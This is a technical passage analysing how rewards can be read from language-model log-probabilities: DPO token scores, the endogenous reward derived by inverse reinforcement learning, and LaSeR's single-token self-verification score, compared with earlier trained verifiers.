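The individual terms can behave quite differently from one another. Suppose every answer to a maths problem has two tokens, where the first is the method and the second is the result. The reference model samples a reliable method half the time and an unreliable one otherwise. Its result is right with probability 0.9 after the reliable method and 0.1 after the unreliable one. The reward is 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.5.

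With such rewards, the value of a state depends only on β and on $p$, the reference model's probability of reaching a right result from there:

$$V = \beta \log\!\big(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\big)$$

This gives 0.717 at the start, 0.955 after the reliable method and 0.247 after the unreliable one. The table lists the scores (β times the log-ratio) under the optimal policy.

| Answer | Reward | Score of first token | Score of second token | Sum |
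|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable method, right result | 1 | 0.238 | 0.045 | 0.283 |
| Reliable method, wrong result | 0 | 0.238 | −0.955 | −0.717 |
| Unreliable method, right result | 1 | −0.470 | 0.753 | 0.283 |
| Unreliable method, wrong result | 0 | −0.470 | −0.247 | −0.717 |

Both right answers have the same sum, but the second token scores 0.045 after the reliable method, where a right result was already likely, and 0.753 after the unreliable method, where a right result is a large improvement. The second answer is wrong, but its first token still scores 0.238 because choosing the reliable method was a good decision.

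The sign of the second token's score separates right from wrong answers here only because that token determines whether the answer is correct. If the policy then adds a full stop, correctness cannot change, so Q equals V and the full stop's score is zero in all four answers. The log-ratio of an ordinary last token may therefore contain no information about correctness, even if the policy is exactly optimal for a correctness reward.

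### Credit for individual tokens

You also can't tell from a token's score when the reward arrived. Suppose the training reward in the example added 0.4 for choosing the reliable method and subtracted 0.4 at the next token. Every complete answer would have the same total reward as before. The value after the reliable method would fall by 0.4, offsetting the added reward, so the optimal policy and all its log-ratios would stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding any function of the next state to the reward and subtracting the same function of the current state changes neither the optimal policy nor the preferences between complete answers to a prompt.

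Rafailov and colleagues also looked at whether token scores can locate mistakes when the training labels only compare whole answers. Learning step-level scores from outcome labels depends on this being possible. They used DPO to train a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. Then, in a correct summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. The altered tokens stood out in the model's log-ratios, while most other tokens kept similar scores. The second error stood out even though it came after the first. We would expect this pattern if the log-ratios were advantages, but the result is qualitative and comes from a few constructed examples, and the paper calls for a large-scale study.

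Rafailov and colleagues also used the policy's probabilities to guide a beam search, which keeps several partial texts at each step and extends the most probable ones. For an optimal policy, a partial text's log-probability already reflects how good its continuations can be. On 256 test posts, keeping five partial texts instead of one raised the win rate, the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the human-preferred one, by 10 to 15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. They interpret this as over-optimisation of the learned reward, in which a wider search finds more texts that the policy rates too highly.

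The advantage formula also helps explain why DPO can lower the probability of chosen answers. The average score of tokens that the reference model itself would write is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right] = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

which is never positive. For the first token in the example, it is −0.116. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers before running DPO, so those answers are typical of what it writes. Their average score then has to fall as the policy moves away.

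### The reward recovered from next-token prediction

The log-ratio measures what training changed, so its information about correctness comes from the reward or labels used in that training. A stronger claim is that next-token prediction alone gives a model a usable reward, without training on rewards or labels.

The claim relies on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains why this suits language. Writing text has obvious states and actions, but no built-in reward like winning a game, so the reward has to come from data. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, start from the text on which a model was trained and treat its authors as experts. They assume that the authors choose tokens to maximise a reward plus an entropy bonus, which favours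 varied choices. The bonus takes the place of the KL penalty, and there is no reference model. With a weight of 1 on the bonus, the value and the optimal policy are

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$$

so the policy is a softmax over Q.

The next step is to look for a reward under which the training texts do as well as possible compared with the best achievable value. For one text, this means maximising its total reward minus $V(s_1)$, the value of the state where it starts. Li and colleagues then express the reward in terms of Q:

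$$r(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})$$

This is the inverse soft Bellman operator. The usual Bellman equation computes Q from the reward and the next state's value, and the inverse operator computes the reward from Q. After the substitution, the values telescope and the quantity to maximise becomes

$$\sum_t \left[ Q(s_t,a_t) - \log \sum_a e^{Q(s_t,a)} \right]$$

Each term is the log-probability that a softmax over Q gives to the token the author wrote. Next-token prediction maximises the same sum, with the network's logits as Q. The logits of a fully trained model are therefore an optimal Q for the inverse problem.

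Applying the inverse operator to the logits $f$ gives the endogenous reward:

$$\hat r(s_t,a_t) = f(s_t,a_t) - \log \sum_a e^{f(s_{t+1},a)} = \log \hat\pi(a_t \mid s_t) + V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the trained model. Summed over an answer, it equals the answer's log-probability plus a constant for the prompt. So the endogenous reward of the theory ranks answers to one prompt exactly as their raw log-probabilities do. The proof gives a new interpretation of a familiar number, and the ranking inherits that number's bias towards short answers.

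### Whether the recovered reward is unique

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a shorter version of the proof in *LC-ERD*, which presents a method for training a model on its own solutions. They write next-token prediction with a softmax over logits, multiply by a constant and arrive at the same inverse objective. They also argue that next-token prediction determines a single reward. Different token rewards can share an optimal policy if they differ by changes in state value, but they say the softmax removes this freedom because it normalises over the vocabulary at every step.

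Adding the same constant to every logit in a state leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it changes the token rewards. For example, subtracting 3 from every logit lowers the value of that state by 3, so the endogenous reward of the token before it rises by 3 and the reward of the token after it falls by 3. Rafailov and colleagues describe the same shift as a free parameter that changes the token rewards without changing the policy. In a real network, the shift can differ between states, because adding one fixed vector to the output weights of every token moves all the logits in a state equally, by an amount that depends on the state.

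An earlier derivation shows what would be needed to settle the matter. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the loss of one inverse method into two terms:

$$\lambda\big(v(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma v(s')\big)^2 - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $v$ is a learned state value, $s'$ is the next state, γ is a discount factor, and λ sets the weight of the first term. The first term is proportional to the square of the token's implied reward, so it favours small rewards among the many that fit a given policy. The second term is ordinary next-token training. Setting λ to zero leaves only this second term, which does not favour small rewards, although Chen and colleagues call their unique reward the one of minimal norm. The extra term can also matter in practice. In Wulfmeier and colleagues' experiments with T5 models,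 fine-tuning with inverse reinforcement learning gave small improvements over next-token training, most clearly in mathematics.

The non-uniqueness does no harm in a plain sum over an answer, because the shifts cancel along with the values. In their experiments, however, Li and colleagues give later tokens less weight, on the grounds that earlier tokens influence what follows. In most tests, each token has 0.95 times the weight of the one before it. With this weighting, the values no longer cancel, so the score depends on logit shifts that next-token prediction leaves undetermined.

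The weighting also means that, for a long answer, the score mostly measures how probable the opening is, whereas the theory concerns a reward for the complete answer. The first 50 tokens have about 92% of the total weight. If a solution gives its result at token 300, that token has about two ten-millionths of the first token's weight.

### Whether the recovered reward tracks truth

Pan and colleagues base the endogenous reward on two assumptions, that writing is a token-level decision process with predictable transitions and that the training data are near-optimal expert demonstrations. The first is harmless, but the second means little until we specify what the experts are optimising, because any distribution over texts is optimal for some reward. If the intended reward is correctness, the second assumption becomes a factual claim about the training text, which is doubtful for text that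 contains errors, fiction, jokes and advertising.

Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the training text gives the wrong one 70% of the time. A perfectly trained model then assigns the wrong answer an endogenous reward that is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This is consistent with the proof, because the reward is recovered from what people wrote and favours true statements only to the extent that people wrote them more often in that context. Better training on the same text would make a model reproduce the misconception more precisely.

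Li and colleagues' error bounds don't remove this problem, because they assume that the writers of the training text are optimal for the true reward. The bounds depend on ε, the largest difference between a token's log-probability under the model and under those writers, across all tokens and contexts. For two answers of $H$ tokens, the recovered reward gives a preference probability within $H\varepsilon/2$ of the true one. With 500 tokens and ε at 0.01, the bound allows an error of 2.5, which is no restriction because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

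A second theorem bounds the shortfall in true reward after reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward. The base model's shortfall is at most proportional to $H^2\varepsilon$, because an early mistake leads to unfamiliar text and further mistakes. After reinforcement learning, the bound is proportional to $H\varepsilon$. If each token's true reward lies between 0 and 1, then for 500 tokens and ε at 0.01, the proof limits the new policy's shortfall to 10 out of a possible 500. But ε is a maximum over all tokens. If the authors would write some rare token one time in a million and the model gives it one chance in ten million, ε is at least 2.3 and the limit rises to 2,300. Both results are upper bounds, so a smaller one for the new policy doesn't prove that it is better than the base model.

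The base model is already the optimal policy for its own endogenous reward when the objective includes an entropy bonus. Reinforcement learning changes the model only because the theorem drops that bonus, and the new policy then concentrates on the most probable answers. In open-ended writing, rewarding each token's log-probability can lead to dull text, which *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) calls triviality bias. Li and colleagues point out that repeating the procedure brings no further gain, since the new policy is already optimal for the reward extracted from it.

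### The results in favour of the endogenous reward

The proponents' best reply is that the reward works on tests whose labels were not used to produce it. Li and colleagues computed the reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured its pairwise accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. The table compares it with two explicitly trained reward models and with the same Qwen model prompted to judge each answer with a yes or no. All values are percentages.

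| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork reward model (8B) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron reward model (340B) | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Same Qwen model, yes or no | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

The endogenous reward matches these reward models without any preference labels, which is a real achievement and shows that an instruction-tuned model's probabilities contain much information about which answers people prefer. But its lead over Skywork is only 0.1 points and could depend on the weighting, which Li and colleagues set differently here than in their other tests. The lead also comes from chat. On maths, where the preferred answer is most likely to be the correct one, the endogenous reward has the lowest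 accuracy of the four methods, only 6.7 points better than guessing. On the hard pairs it does no better than guessing, although Skywork does slightly worse.

Li and colleagues also argue that a user can change the standard of judgement by changing the instructions. They tested this on preferences from four domains. The reward agreed with 76.9% of the academic preferences when the instructions were for academic writing, but with only 30.4% when they were for entertainment. With the entertainment instructions, it agreed with 72.1% of the entertainment preferences. This flexibility is useful where the right answer depends on the reader, but it can be a drawback in a verifier, because a correct proof shouldn't become incorrect when the instructions ask for a different style.

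For their third piece of evidence, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics, using the model's own endogenous reward and no answer key. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 63.0% to 67.4%. They see this as the self-improvement their theory predicts.

However, the improvement may have little to do with judging correctness. In the experiment described in the introduction, even random rewards raised this model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, and Li and colleagues report no random-reward run for comparison. Their reward also gave almost no weight to the later parts of a solution, including the final result when the solution was long. In the sample they print, the base model starts writing Python code and makes up its output, while the trained model gives a clear and concise solution. Learning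 to write conventional solutions could raise the model's accuracy even if the reward cannot tell a right result from a wrong one.

Li and colleagues accept part of this objection. They warn that a model might reward itself for false statements that fit its learned patterns, and they suggest adding occasional feedback from people or a rule-based checker. Chen and colleagues similarly object that the plain endogenous reward measures likelihood and not whether an argument is sound. Their method samples 64 solutions to each problem, keeps those that pass a check of the final answer, and uses them to build a consensus distribution over next tokens. The reward for a token is its log-probability under the base model plus a bonus for moving the policy closer to the consensus. The undetermined state values cancel in this combination, so the method doesn't need the uniqueness claim.

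Chen and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-72B reaches 46.2% accuracy on the MATH benchmark as a base model, 53.9% with the endogenous reward and 65.2% with their own method. The two methods differ in several components, so the 11.3-point gap doesn't measure what the answer check contributes. Without the consensus distribution, their method still reached 61.2%. They describe the approach as self-evolution without external supervision, but the answer check requires a verifier or known answers, which supply new information about correctness.

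The check is also weaker than their theory requires. Their proof that filtering makes the reward unbiased assumes that only sound reasoning passes, but in one of their examples, a sign error and a factorisation error cancel out and the solution reaches the correct value of 4.

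## How one chosen token can carry the score of an answer

The final token of an ordinary answer can have a log-ratio of zero whether the answer is right or wrong, because no choice at that point changes the result. LaSeR, the self-grading method of Yang and colleagues, adds a one-token verdict after the answer and gives it a separate reward, so the verdict's log-ratio depends on whether the answer is correct. With a suitable token, the unknown constant in the whole-answer formula also almost disappears, so the score estimates the reward itself.

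### A verdict as a separate decision

Take a problem $x$ and a finished solution $y$. The policy reads both and writes one more token, $z$. Two tokens in the vocabulary count as verdicts, $z_c$ for "correct" and $z_i$ for "incorrect". A verdict earns 1 if it agrees with the answer checker's reward $r(x,y)$, and everything else earns 0:

$$\hat r(x,y,z) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z = z_c \text{ and } r(x,y) = 1, \text{ or } z = z_i \text{ and } r(x,y) = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

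The verification objective has the same form as the KL-regularised objective, with a separate coefficient β_v. For one problem and solution, it is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,y)}\big[\hat r(x,y,z)\big] - \beta_v\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x,y) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,y)\big)$$

The problem and the solution together take the place of the prompt, and the verdict takes the place of the answer. The optimal policy therefore satisfies

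$$\hat r(x,y,z) = \beta_v \log \frac{\pi^*(z \mid x,y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x,y)} + \beta_v \log Z(x,y)$$

The solution is now part of the input, so the formula doesn't include its probability or length, and another model or a person could have written it. Yang and colleagues reject the whole-answer score partly because it sums log-ratios over every token, which gives long solutions more extreme scores, and wrong solutions tend to be longer.

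### Why the normalising constant is close to 1

The normalising constant is now a sum over single tokens. Exactly one of the two verdict tokens earns the reward, depending on whether the solution is correct. If the reference model gives that token probability $p$, then

$$Z(x,y) = (1 - p) + p\,e^{1/\beta_v} = 1 + p\,\big(e^{1/\beta_v} - 1\big)$$

For whole answers, $p$ was the reference model's success rate, which varies so widely between problems that their scores can't be compared. Here $p$ is the probability of one particular token after an answer has ended. Developers don't specifically train models to predict what follows an answer, and Yang and colleagues find that $p$ is about $e^{-23}$, or one in ten billion, for an unused token.

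They set β_v to 0.1, which makes $e^{1/\beta_v}$ about 22,026. The product $p\,e^{1/\beta_v}$ is then about 0.0000023, and β_v log Z is about 0.0000002. Leaving it out gives

$$r(x,y) \approx \beta_v \big[\log \pi^*(z_c \mid x,y) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_c \mid x,y)\big]$$

If the solution is correct, the reward for $z_c$ is 1 and the right-hand side is 1. If the solution is wrong, the reward is 0, the probability of $z_c$ stays the same as under the reference model, and the right-hand side is 0. These values are the same for easy and hard problems, so a threshold of 0.5 makes sense here, unlike for the whole-answer score.

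The optimal policy under this objective writes the right verdict only about twice in a million attempts, so its average reward is almost zero. The approximation depends on this rarity, because Z is close to 1 only while verdicts remain very rare. Sampled text would almost never contain a verdict, but the probability of $z_c$ is 22,026 times higher after a correct solution than after a wrong one, and anyone with access to the model's log-probabilities can read that difference directly.

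### The reference constant and the lower limit on β_v

The formula still contains the reference model's log-probability for $z_c$, which would normally take a second model to compute. Yang and colleagues measured this log-probability on 300 problem–solution pairs, using two base models and two tokens for each model. The unused token in Qwen2.5-7B marks the start of an image, and the one in OctoThinker-3B, which is derived from Llama 3.2, is a reserved token with no assigned purpose. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these measurements.

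| Reference model and token | Mean log-probability | Standard deviation | Target for a correct answer at β_v = 0.1 | Smallest possible β_v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, "Yes" | −9.13 | 0.13 | +0.87 | 0.110 |
| OctoThinker-3B, "Yes" | −11.19 | 1.92 | −1.19 | 0.089 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unused token | −23.11 | 0.04 | −13.11 | 0.043 |
| OctoThinker-3B, unused token | −24.87 | 1.18 | −14.87 | 0.040 |

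Because the values vary so little, Yang and colleagues replace them with a constant, $c_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which they set to −23 for Qwen and −25 for OctoThinker. The last-token score becomes

$$s(x,y) = \beta_v\big[\log \pi(z_c \mid x,y) - c_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

and needs only the policy. They also checked whether the constant holds as the policy's solutions change during training. Over 1,000 training steps, the mean for Qwen's unused token stayed close to −23. In a direct comparison after 200 steps, the constant and the exact reference value gave almost the same verification F1, 79.4% and 79.3%.

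The score reaches 1 when the token's log-probability is $c_{\mathrm{ref}} + 1/\beta_v$. For the unused Qwen token this is −23 + 10 = −13, a probability of about two in a million. For Qwen's "Yes" it is −9.13 + 10 = +0.87, which would be a probability of 2.39. Since a log-probability can't exceed zero, the target is only attainable if

$$\beta_v \ge \frac{1}{|c_{\mathrm{ref}}|}$$

This limit follows from the formula but doesn't appear in LaSeR's derivation. Yang and colleagues originally set the product of $p$ and $e^{1/\beta_v}$ to zero without a condition on $\beta_v$. Their conference version adds that this requires "an appropriate choice" of $\beta_v$, and the limit gives a minimum value for $\beta_v$.

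Below the limit, the exact formula still works, and only the approximation that Z is close to 1 fails. For Qwen's "Yes" with β_v at 0.1, Z is 3.39. The true optimum gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70 after a correct solution, for a score of 0.88. A policy pushed toward a score of 1 would raise the probability of "Yes" to 1 and still score only 0.91.

A value exactly at the limit doesn't work either, because the target probability is then 1 and Z is 2. Yang and colleagues give the example of the unused token with β_v at 0.05, which makes the target log-probability −3, or a probability of about 5%. Z is still only 1.05, so the approximation is accurate, but they warn that such a large probability would interfere with the model's reasoning. In their tests, varying β_v between 0.1 and 0.5 made little difference to how well the policy learned the score.

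The same derivation works for rewards other than 0 and 1. Suppose that a right verdict earns $\hat r_c$ and everything else earns $\hat r_i$. Almost all of the reference model's probability is on tokens that earn $\hat r_i$, so Z is approximately $e^{\hat r_i/\beta_v}$ and

$$\beta_v \log \frac{\pi^*(z_c \mid x,y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_c \mid x,y)} \approx \begin{cases} \hat r_c - \hat r_i & \text{if the solution is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

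Only the gap between the two rewards affects the probabilities, and the smallest possible β_v grows in proportion to that gap. With rewards of 1 and −1, this minimum doubles to 0.087 for the unused Qwen token, and at a β_v of 0.1 the target for a correct answer is already −3.

### The squared-error loss

The derivation describes the optimum of a reinforcement learning problem, but LaSeR never solves that problem by reinforcement learning. It trains the policy to satisfy the formula, by minimising the squared difference between the score and the checker's reward:

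$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta_v[\log \pi(z_c \mid x,y) - c_{\mathrm{ref}}] - r(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

Yang and colleagues add this loss to the ordinary training on mathematics problems with a weight of 0.1, because a weight of 0.5 damaged the policy's reasoning more. The policy writes solutions, the checker grades them, and each grade is used both as the reward for the solution and as the label for the score. The derivation needed the "incorrect" token $z_i$, but the loss involves only $z_c$, so training does not act on $z_i$ directly.

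A model can't always distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. If it can't distinguish between the solutions in a group, and 70% of them are correct, the squared error is smallest when each scores 0.7, which puts the token's log-probability at −16. A score of 0.7 is also optimal for the verification objective, because it is the average reward for writing $z_c$ after one of these solutions. So far, the score is an estimate of the probability that a solution is correct.

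Class weights change that interpretation. In each step, Yang and colleagues count the correct solutions, $N_c$, and the incorrect ones, $N_i$, and weight the two groups so that they contribute equally:

$$w_c = \frac{N_c + N_i}{2N_c}, \qquad w_i = \frac{N_c + N_i}{2N_i}$$

Their batches contain 1,024 solutions (128 problems with eight solutions each). If 768 are correct, each correct solution has a weight of 0.67 and each incorrect one a weight of 2. For a solution with probability $q$ of being correct, the weighted loss is smallest at a score of

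$$\frac{w_c\,q}{w_c\,q + w_i\,(1-q)}$$

With these weights, a solution that is correct with probability 0.75 should score 0.5. The threshold of 0.5 therefore accepts solutions that are more likely to be correct than the average solution in the batch. This balances the errors on correct and incorrect solutions, as intended. However, the score matches the probability of correctness only if the batch contains equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.

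The labels also determine what the score measures. In these runs, the checker gives 1 only if both the final answer and its format are right, so a correct answer in the wrong format is labeled wrong. The loss trains the policy to predict the checker's output, so if the checker regularly rejects correct answers of a certain form, the policy should learn to give them low scores too.

### The role of β_v without a KL penalty

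Yang and colleagues' main runs apply no KL penalty to the solutions. They also don't train on the verification objective itself, so there is no penalty with weight β_v. β_v appears only in the squared-error loss, where it works as a scale. A value of 0.1 places correct and incorrect answers 10 units of log-probability apart, and 0.2 would place them 5 apart.

The missing penalty matters much less here than for the whole-answer score. The last-token score comes close to the reward because it is trained to, using a loss that one could have written down without any theory of optimal policies. The theory gives a reason for choosing this form of score, with a rare token and a moderate target. Like any classifier, the score may or may not generalise to new problems.

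With β_v at 0.1 and the constant at −23, the formula allows any score up to 2.3, not just scores between 0 and 1. On five mathematics benchmarks, however, the scores from Yang and colleagues' three models ranged only from −0.085 to 1.031. The models had evidently learned the 0-to-1 scale, but a model could keep its scores in this range and still give the high scores to wrong answers.

### What "any token" means

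Yang and colleagues write that the reward equals a score computed from "any pre-specified token". The derivation puts no condition on the token's meaning, so a developer may choose any token that is rare enough under the reference model. Training must then connect that token to correctness. Yang and colleagues do not claim that every token's log-probability already reflects the model's assessment of an answer.

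Before training, the log-ratio of the chosen token is zero after every solution, as in DPO. Replacing the exact reference value with the constant moves the scores slightly away from zero, but for Qwen's unused token their standard deviation is only 0.004. Using "Yes" as the token also barely distinguishes between solutions, because its log-probability after a finished answer varies by only 0.13 on Qwen, or 0.013 on the scale of the score. No question comes before "Yes", so there is no particular reason to expect the reference model to treat it as a comment on the solution.

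Ordinary reinforcement learning couldn't teach the connection because it can only reward verdicts that the policy writes. At a log-probability of −23, the policy would write the unused token about once in ten billion draws. A run of 1,000 steps with 1,024 solutions each has about a million draws, so the chance of seeing the token even once is roughly one in 10,000. The squared-error loss computes the token's log-probability after every solution and adjusts it directly, so the policy never has to write the token.

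The score is therefore linked to correctness only through the checker's labels. The model's existing abilities determine which features of a solution the training can use, but without labels the token has no meaning. Training the policy's reasoning also requires the labels. When the score alone supplied the reasoning reward, training collapsed, even though the checker still supervised the score.

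*TOPReward* (2026) describes a reward for robots that needs no further training. A model that processes both video and text receives a recording of a robot arm and the statement that the robot completes a given task, and the reward is the probability of the token "True". The method uses "True" because its average probability differed most between successful and failed attempts, of the tokens compared. The model learned the link between "True" and success in its earlier training, and the prompt draws on that link, which an unused token lacks.

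A third route is to have the policy write out its verdicts and reward them. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) collects a model's own solutions, balances and filters them, and then trains the model by reinforcement learning to judge whether they are correct. A rule-based checker supplies the reward. This works because a model asked for a judgement often gives one, so there are verdicts to reward. In these experiments, training on verification alone also improved the model's problem-solving.

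### Where in the text to read the token

The score is the log-probability of $z_c$ at the position just after the end token. Computing it during training takes no extra computation, because the software already computes log-probabilities for the finished solutions, and Yang and colleagues put $z_c$ in the first empty position. In use, it should take one more step of the model after the solution ends. The code that Yang and colleagues released instead appends the token to each finished solution and runs the model over the text again, because computing the score during generation would require changes to the generation software. This second pass still takes much less computation than generating a written verdict.

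Yang and colleagues also consider reading the score one position earlier, where the model predicts the end token, which would save the extra step. The reference log-probability there is about −28, so the target for a correct answer is −18. But at that position the policy can generate $z_c$ instead of the end token. In a few cases during training, it did so and then continued generating, which made training less stable. At the target probability, this should almost never happen, even in a million solutions, so the probability of $z_c$ was presumably well above its target in some cases. At the later position, the policy can't generate $z_c$ by accident because generation has already stopped.

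### Comparison with an explicit reward model

An explicit reward model computes its score from the final hidden state, the vector of numbers that the network produces at its last layer. If $h$ is the hidden state after the solution, the score is $u \cdot h + b$, where training sets the vector $u$ and the number $b$. A language model computes its logits from the same kind of vector. Each token $v$ has its own weight vector $w_v$, and its logit is $w_v \cdot h$. Applying the softmax and taking the logarithm gives

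$$\log \pi(z_c \mid x,y) = w_c \cdot h - \log \sum_v e^{w_v \cdot h}$$

where $w_c$ is the weight vector of the chosen token. The last-token score is therefore

$$s(x,y) = \beta_v\, w_c \cdot h \;-\; \beta_v \log \sum_v e^{w_v \cdot h} \;-\; \beta_v\, c_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

The first term is a linear function of the hidden state, like $u \cdot h$, and the last is a constant, like $b$. The only real difference from $u \cdot h + b$ is the middle term, the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. If one token, $m$, has almost all the probability at this position, the denominator is close to $e^{w_m \cdot h}$ and the score is again linear, $\beta_v (w_c - w_m) \cdot h$ plus a constant. In general the middle term isn't linear, but it keeps the score from depending on the undetermined shifts that affect the endogenous reward, because adding the same number to every logit changes the first two terms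 equally and the changes cancel.

LaSeR thus comes close to training an explicit reward model on the policy's own hidden states. The chosen token's weight vector serves as the linear layer that a reward model would add, and because the token is otherwise unused, training can change this vector without damaging the model's use of a real word. We would therefore expect the two designs to be about equally accurate given the same network and labels, and Yang and colleagues' comparison with such a reward model is consistent with this. LaSeR's practical advantage is that the same network solves and grades, so it has already processed the solution when it grades it.

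A very similar design is older than reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K and trained GPT-3 models to grade solutions to its problems. They reserved one special token in the vocabulary and computed the grade from its logit:

$$\text{grade} = \text{gain} \times \text{logit} + \text{bias}$$

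Cobbe and colleagues learned the gain and the bias. LaSeR fixes the gain at β_v and the bias at $-\beta_v c_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and uses the log-probability instead of the logit. Cobbe and colleagues also used a squared-error loss, and labeled each solution only by whether its final answer was correct. They kept the grader separate from the model that wrote the solutions to avoid overfitting, but said it should be possible to combine the two.

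Two of their results bear on LaSeR's design. Graders that also continued ordinary next-token training were better than graders trained only to grade, so the two tasks can share a network without harming grading. Graders trained to give a grade after every token learned more slowly than those trained to grade only the complete solution, but they ended up better, while the latter soon began to overfit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, removed most of the difference between the two. LaSeR grades only at the end, but it keeps generating new solutions during training, which should reduce the risk of memorising a fixed set.

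### Cross-entropy on the same token

The usual way to train a classifier inside a language model is cross-entropy, the loss of next-token prediction. It would raise the log-probability of $z_c$ after correct solutions and of $z_i$ after incorrect ones:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) \log \pi(z_c \mid x,y) + (1 - r(x,y)) \log \pi(z_i \mid x,y)\big]$$

This loss reaches its minimum only when the right verdict has a probability of 1. An unused token's log-probability therefore has to rise from −23 to 0, whereas LaSeR raises it only to −13. Yang and colleagues describe cross-entropy as a special case of their framework, because the optimal probability of $z_c$ after a correct solution approaches 1 as β_v shrinks. This holds for the exact formula, but in the approximation that LaSeR uses, the target probability reaches 1 at the lower limit on β_v and exceeds 1 below that limit.

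They compared the two losses on Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B already trained with reinforcement learning. With cross-entropy, the policy solved markedly fewer training problems, and the loss fell very slowly. They conclude that forcing a probability from almost 0 to 1 is difficult and interferes with reasoning.

The distance to the target may be only part of the explanation, because the two losses also had different slopes at the start, even though both had a weight of 0.1. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the relevant log-probability was −1 for every solution. The slope of the squared error, before class weights, was $2\beta_v(0 - 1) = -0.2$ for a correct solution and zero for an incorrect one. Cross-entropy was therefore at least five times as steep for each solution, and giving it a smaller weight might have reduced the interference.

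Cobbe and colleagues found a negligible difference when they replaced squared error with cross-entropy. But their grade was a separate output, so neither loss required the special token to become the model's most likely next word. This fits Yang and colleagues' account, in which the harm comes from requiring a large probability rather than from the form of the loss function.

### Reading the probability of "Yes"

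Cross-entropy training works well when the scored token follows a question. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) append "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" to a solution and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. They train the model with cross-entropy to reply "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each. Because the score is a probability, it needs no reference model, β_v or constant, and by definition it can reach its upper limit of 1.

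This score is also more accurate than the whole-answer score of a model trained with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. The simple version with a direct "Yes" or "No" was about as good as, or slightly better than, a classifier that applies a sigmoid to the logit of a special token. So when the labels are the same, it seems to matter little whether the judgement comes from a familiar word or a reserved token.

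Zhang and colleagues' results also limit what we can conclude from LaSeR's trouble with cross-entropy. They used cross-entropy to train one model both to write correct solutions and to verify them. Each task helped the other, although too much solution writing could reduce verification accuracy. They used supervised training on a fixed dataset, and their model gave its verdict after an explicit question, to which "Yes" and "No" are natural replies. In LaSeR, Yang and colleagues placed unfamiliar tokens after the end of the text and trained during reinforcement learning. Their finding therefore applies to that setting, not to training verdicts with cross-entropy in general.

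The larger gains in *Generative Verifiers* come from a version that reasons before its verdict. The model writes a step-by-step check of the solution and then answers whether the solution is correct. The score is the average probability of "Yes" over 32 such checks. In one example, a man subscribes to two streaming services that cost $10 each, and the solution mistakenly counts $10 for the two together. The classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The reasoning verifier, which took account of the word "each" in the problem, gave it 0.0015.

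The average gains are smaller than this example suggests. Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers only on grade-school problems, then used them to pick the best of 32 solutions to harder ones. In abstract algebra, the classifier raised accuracy from 37.9% to 50%, and the reasoning verifier raised it to 53.5%. In elementary mathematics, the two reached 90.6% and 91.1%. Like the classifier, the last-token score can only use what the network has computed by the end of the solution, so it may miss mistakes that take further reasoning to find. But it uses only one token per solution, while the reasoning verifier writes 32 separate checks.

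## Ranking tests of whole-answer scores

Researchers can test the whole-answer score on any policy whose reference model is available because, unlike the last-token score, it doesn't have to be trained into the policy with a special loss. They take answers of known quality, compute each answer's log-ratio and check whether the better answers score higher. With preference pairs, they measure pairwise accuracy. In a best-of-N test, a model writes N answers to each problem, and they measure how often the highest-scoring answer is correct.

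These tests only compare answers to the same prompt, so the unknown constant for each prompt doesn't affect the results. High accuracy therefore doesn't mean the score could accept or reject a single answer.

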